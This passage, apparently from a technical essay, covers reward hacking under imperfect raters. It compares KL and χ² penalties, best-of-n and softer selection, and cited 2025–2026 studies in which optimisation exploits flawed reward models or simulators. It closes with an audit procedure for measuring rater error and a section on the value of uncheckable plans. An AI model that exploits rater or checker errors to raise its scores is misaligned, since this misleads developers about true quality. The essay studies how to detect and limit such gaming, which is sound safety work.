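| Small grid game | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the flawed reward made every model worse than its starting point without a penalty, and better with the χ² penalty. The χ² penalty's advantage over the KL penalty was small for the chatbot, where a larger reward model's scores were used in place of true quality. A developer who cannot see true quality would have to set the penalty weight without such results. The theory suggests a weight of √(1 − r²) times the standard deviation of the ratings, but using it requires a good estimate of r.

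The penalised model achieved 86% of the possible improvement in glucose control but only 11% in pandemic policy. The method can make good behaviour more common only if the starting model already shows it reasonably often. Suppose a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, and training makes it succeed half the time. Then χ² is about 250,000, and even at r = 0.95 the rating would have to rise by 156 standard deviations before the theorem guaranteed any improvement. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly when the starting model can already do the task.

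### Recent tests of softer selection

Best-of-n can use the same idea without training. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that adding candidates makes it more likely that a good answer is among them, but also gives the rater more chances to pick a bad answer by mistake. Their alternative gives answers rated below a cutoff no weight and weights the rest in proportion to how far their ratings exceed it. With a cutoff of 5, an answer rated 25 is ten times as likely to be chosen as an equally common answer rated 7. Ideal training with a KL penalty of weight 1 would make it 66 million times as likely.

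Huang and colleagues compared best-of-n with their own, more cautious method on school mathematics, using up to 8,192 candidates from a small model. With the weakest reward model, best-of-n reduced accuracy by 5.6% relative to the starting model, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and their method by 12.4%. Caution helped more with the poor rater than it hurt with the good one, though many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant, and they tuned their method's strictness.

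In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested selection on a simulated robot arm in 60 tasks. The robot proposed several movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors chose among them. Increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 raised average safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%, compared with 49.8% for an accurate simulator. But more candidates sometimes lowered safe completion. In one group of tasks near people, it fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75.

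They then drew at random, favouring high scores, instead of always choosing the top score. At the best settings, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% with one type of simulator error, from 47.8% to 52.2% with another, and from 44.5% to 45.8% with a third. Reweighting the scores for safety and progress helped in some cases and hurt in others, and no single setting was best throughout.

A safety filter did not solve the problem. When Khattar and colleagues allowed only movements that the simulator predicted to be safe, the number of unsafe choices rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75 candidates. The filter relied on the same faulty predictions.

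The KL penalty remains the most popular limit on optimisation in RLHF as of 2026, according to Lambert. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that it bounds how far a model moves from its starting point but does not ensure that the model moves towards correct answers. The penalty helps only if training would otherwise make the model worse. In one experiment in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training was already reducing the model's exploitation of the checker, and a stronger KL penalty undid that benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

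The path that training takes can matter, as well as how far the model ends up from its starting point. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) describes training in stages, each of which penalises distance from the latest model. In theory, k stages should give the same result as one stage with a penalty k times weaker. The two approaches earned similar ratings, but staged training achieved significantly higher true reward.

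### Auditing for dependence

All these methods work better if the developer knows something about the errors. An audit can take four steps.

1. Draw a random sample of outputs and a separate sample of the highest-rated ones, and hide the ratings from the auditors.
2. Establish the quality of each output as well as the budget allows, through long expert review, small trials or experiments.
3. In the random sample, measure the spread of quality and of error at each level of complexity.
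4. Predict the quality of the top-rated sample as if error were independent of quality, and compare the prediction with what the auditors found.

The last step matters because even a rater with independent errors overrates the outputs it rates highest. In the earlier normal example, outputs rated 5 had an average error of 4, so an error of that size doesn't suggest that the rater's errors depend on quality. An average quality of −2 would suggest this, because independent errors cannot make selection worse than chance.

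A random sample and a sample of the top-rated outputs are both necessary. Suppose 10 outputs in a million are harmful and have very high ratings. A random sample of 200 has a 0.2% chance of containing one of them, while the top 200 would probably contain all ten. But the top sample alone is misleading about whether error depends on quality. Its outputs have similar ratings, so the better ones must have smaller errors, and error and quality will look negatively correlated even if they are independent in the whole pool.

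Auditors' mistakes can also look like dependence. If an auditor judges an output 1 point too good, the output's measured quality goes up by 1 and the rating's measured error goes down by 1. Auditors' mistakes with a variance of 0.5 therefore lower the measured covariance between quality and error by 0.5. Two separate audits with unrelated mistakes fix this, much as two outside measures did for panels of judges, if the developer calculates the error from one audit and takes the quality from the other.

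We can estimate g in the complexity model by comparing plans at different levels of complexity. If the spread of quality doubles between short and medium plans while the spread of errors triples, g is ln 3/ln 2, or about 1.6. It is a guess that this figure also holds for plans far more complex than any the auditors could assess.

One can also use audit results to set the selection pressure directly. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) introduce HedgeTune in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. It uses outputs with both a rating and a true score to calculate the number of candidates at which average quality peaks. In a test where they made the ratings misleading only for the top 5% of 60,000 responses, softer selection tuned this way achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 candidates onward.

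The procedure relies on a theorem that average quality has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stricter. Khalaf and colleagues state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it fails for some. Suppose an answer is worth 1 if its rating lies between the 60th and 80th percentiles or between the 99.9th and 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. Average quality is then 0.30 for best-of-3, 0.03 for best-of-30, 0.54 for best-of-1,000 and nearly 0 for best-of-100,000. The theorem holds for best-of-n if quality changes direction at most once as the rating rises. An audit should therefore cover ratings as high as those the developer means to select, and the developer should repeat it after training, because training changes the model's outputs.

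### What keeping to checkable plans costs

The safest rule in the table is to rank verified work separately, but a developer who then acts only on the verified list can miss out on a lot. The plans with the largest benefits may be ones that nobody can check, such as reorganising how a laboratory responds to incidents. The usual reply is that nobody can tell value from error in unchecked work, so a developer who ignores it loses no value they could have identified.

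Whether this reply is right depends on how widely the errors vary. Suppose checkable plans have a standard deviation in quality of 1 and no rating error, and uncheckable plans have a standard deviation of 10. Both kinds average zero, and all distributions are normal. The best of 100 checkable plans is worth 2.5 on average.

| Error on uncheckable plans (standard deviation) | Average quality of the highest-rated of 100 |
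|---|---|
| 0 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 17.7 |
| 32 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 2.5 |

The reply is correct for the widest errors. Although the uncheckable list contains a plan worth 25, choosing from it by rating then gains no more than keeping to the checkable list. With errors of 32, keeping to checkable plans gives up 5 points. But if uncheckable plans do 5 points of harm on average, choosing among them by rating has no advantage over keeping to checkable plans at errors of 32, and is 5 points worse at errors of 100. The case for taking the risk therefore depends on evidence about the average uncheckable plan, which we can't get from ratings alone.

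A developer may also be able to check a few of the plans that are too expensive to check in bulk. Even with errors of 100, if auditors could establish the true worth of the ten highest-rated of these plans, the best of the ten would be worth about 17 on average. Most of that gain comes from the audit, because with errors this large the ten plans are chosen almost at random. Spending money on checking a few ambitious plans well can then be worth far more than spending it on rating thousands more.
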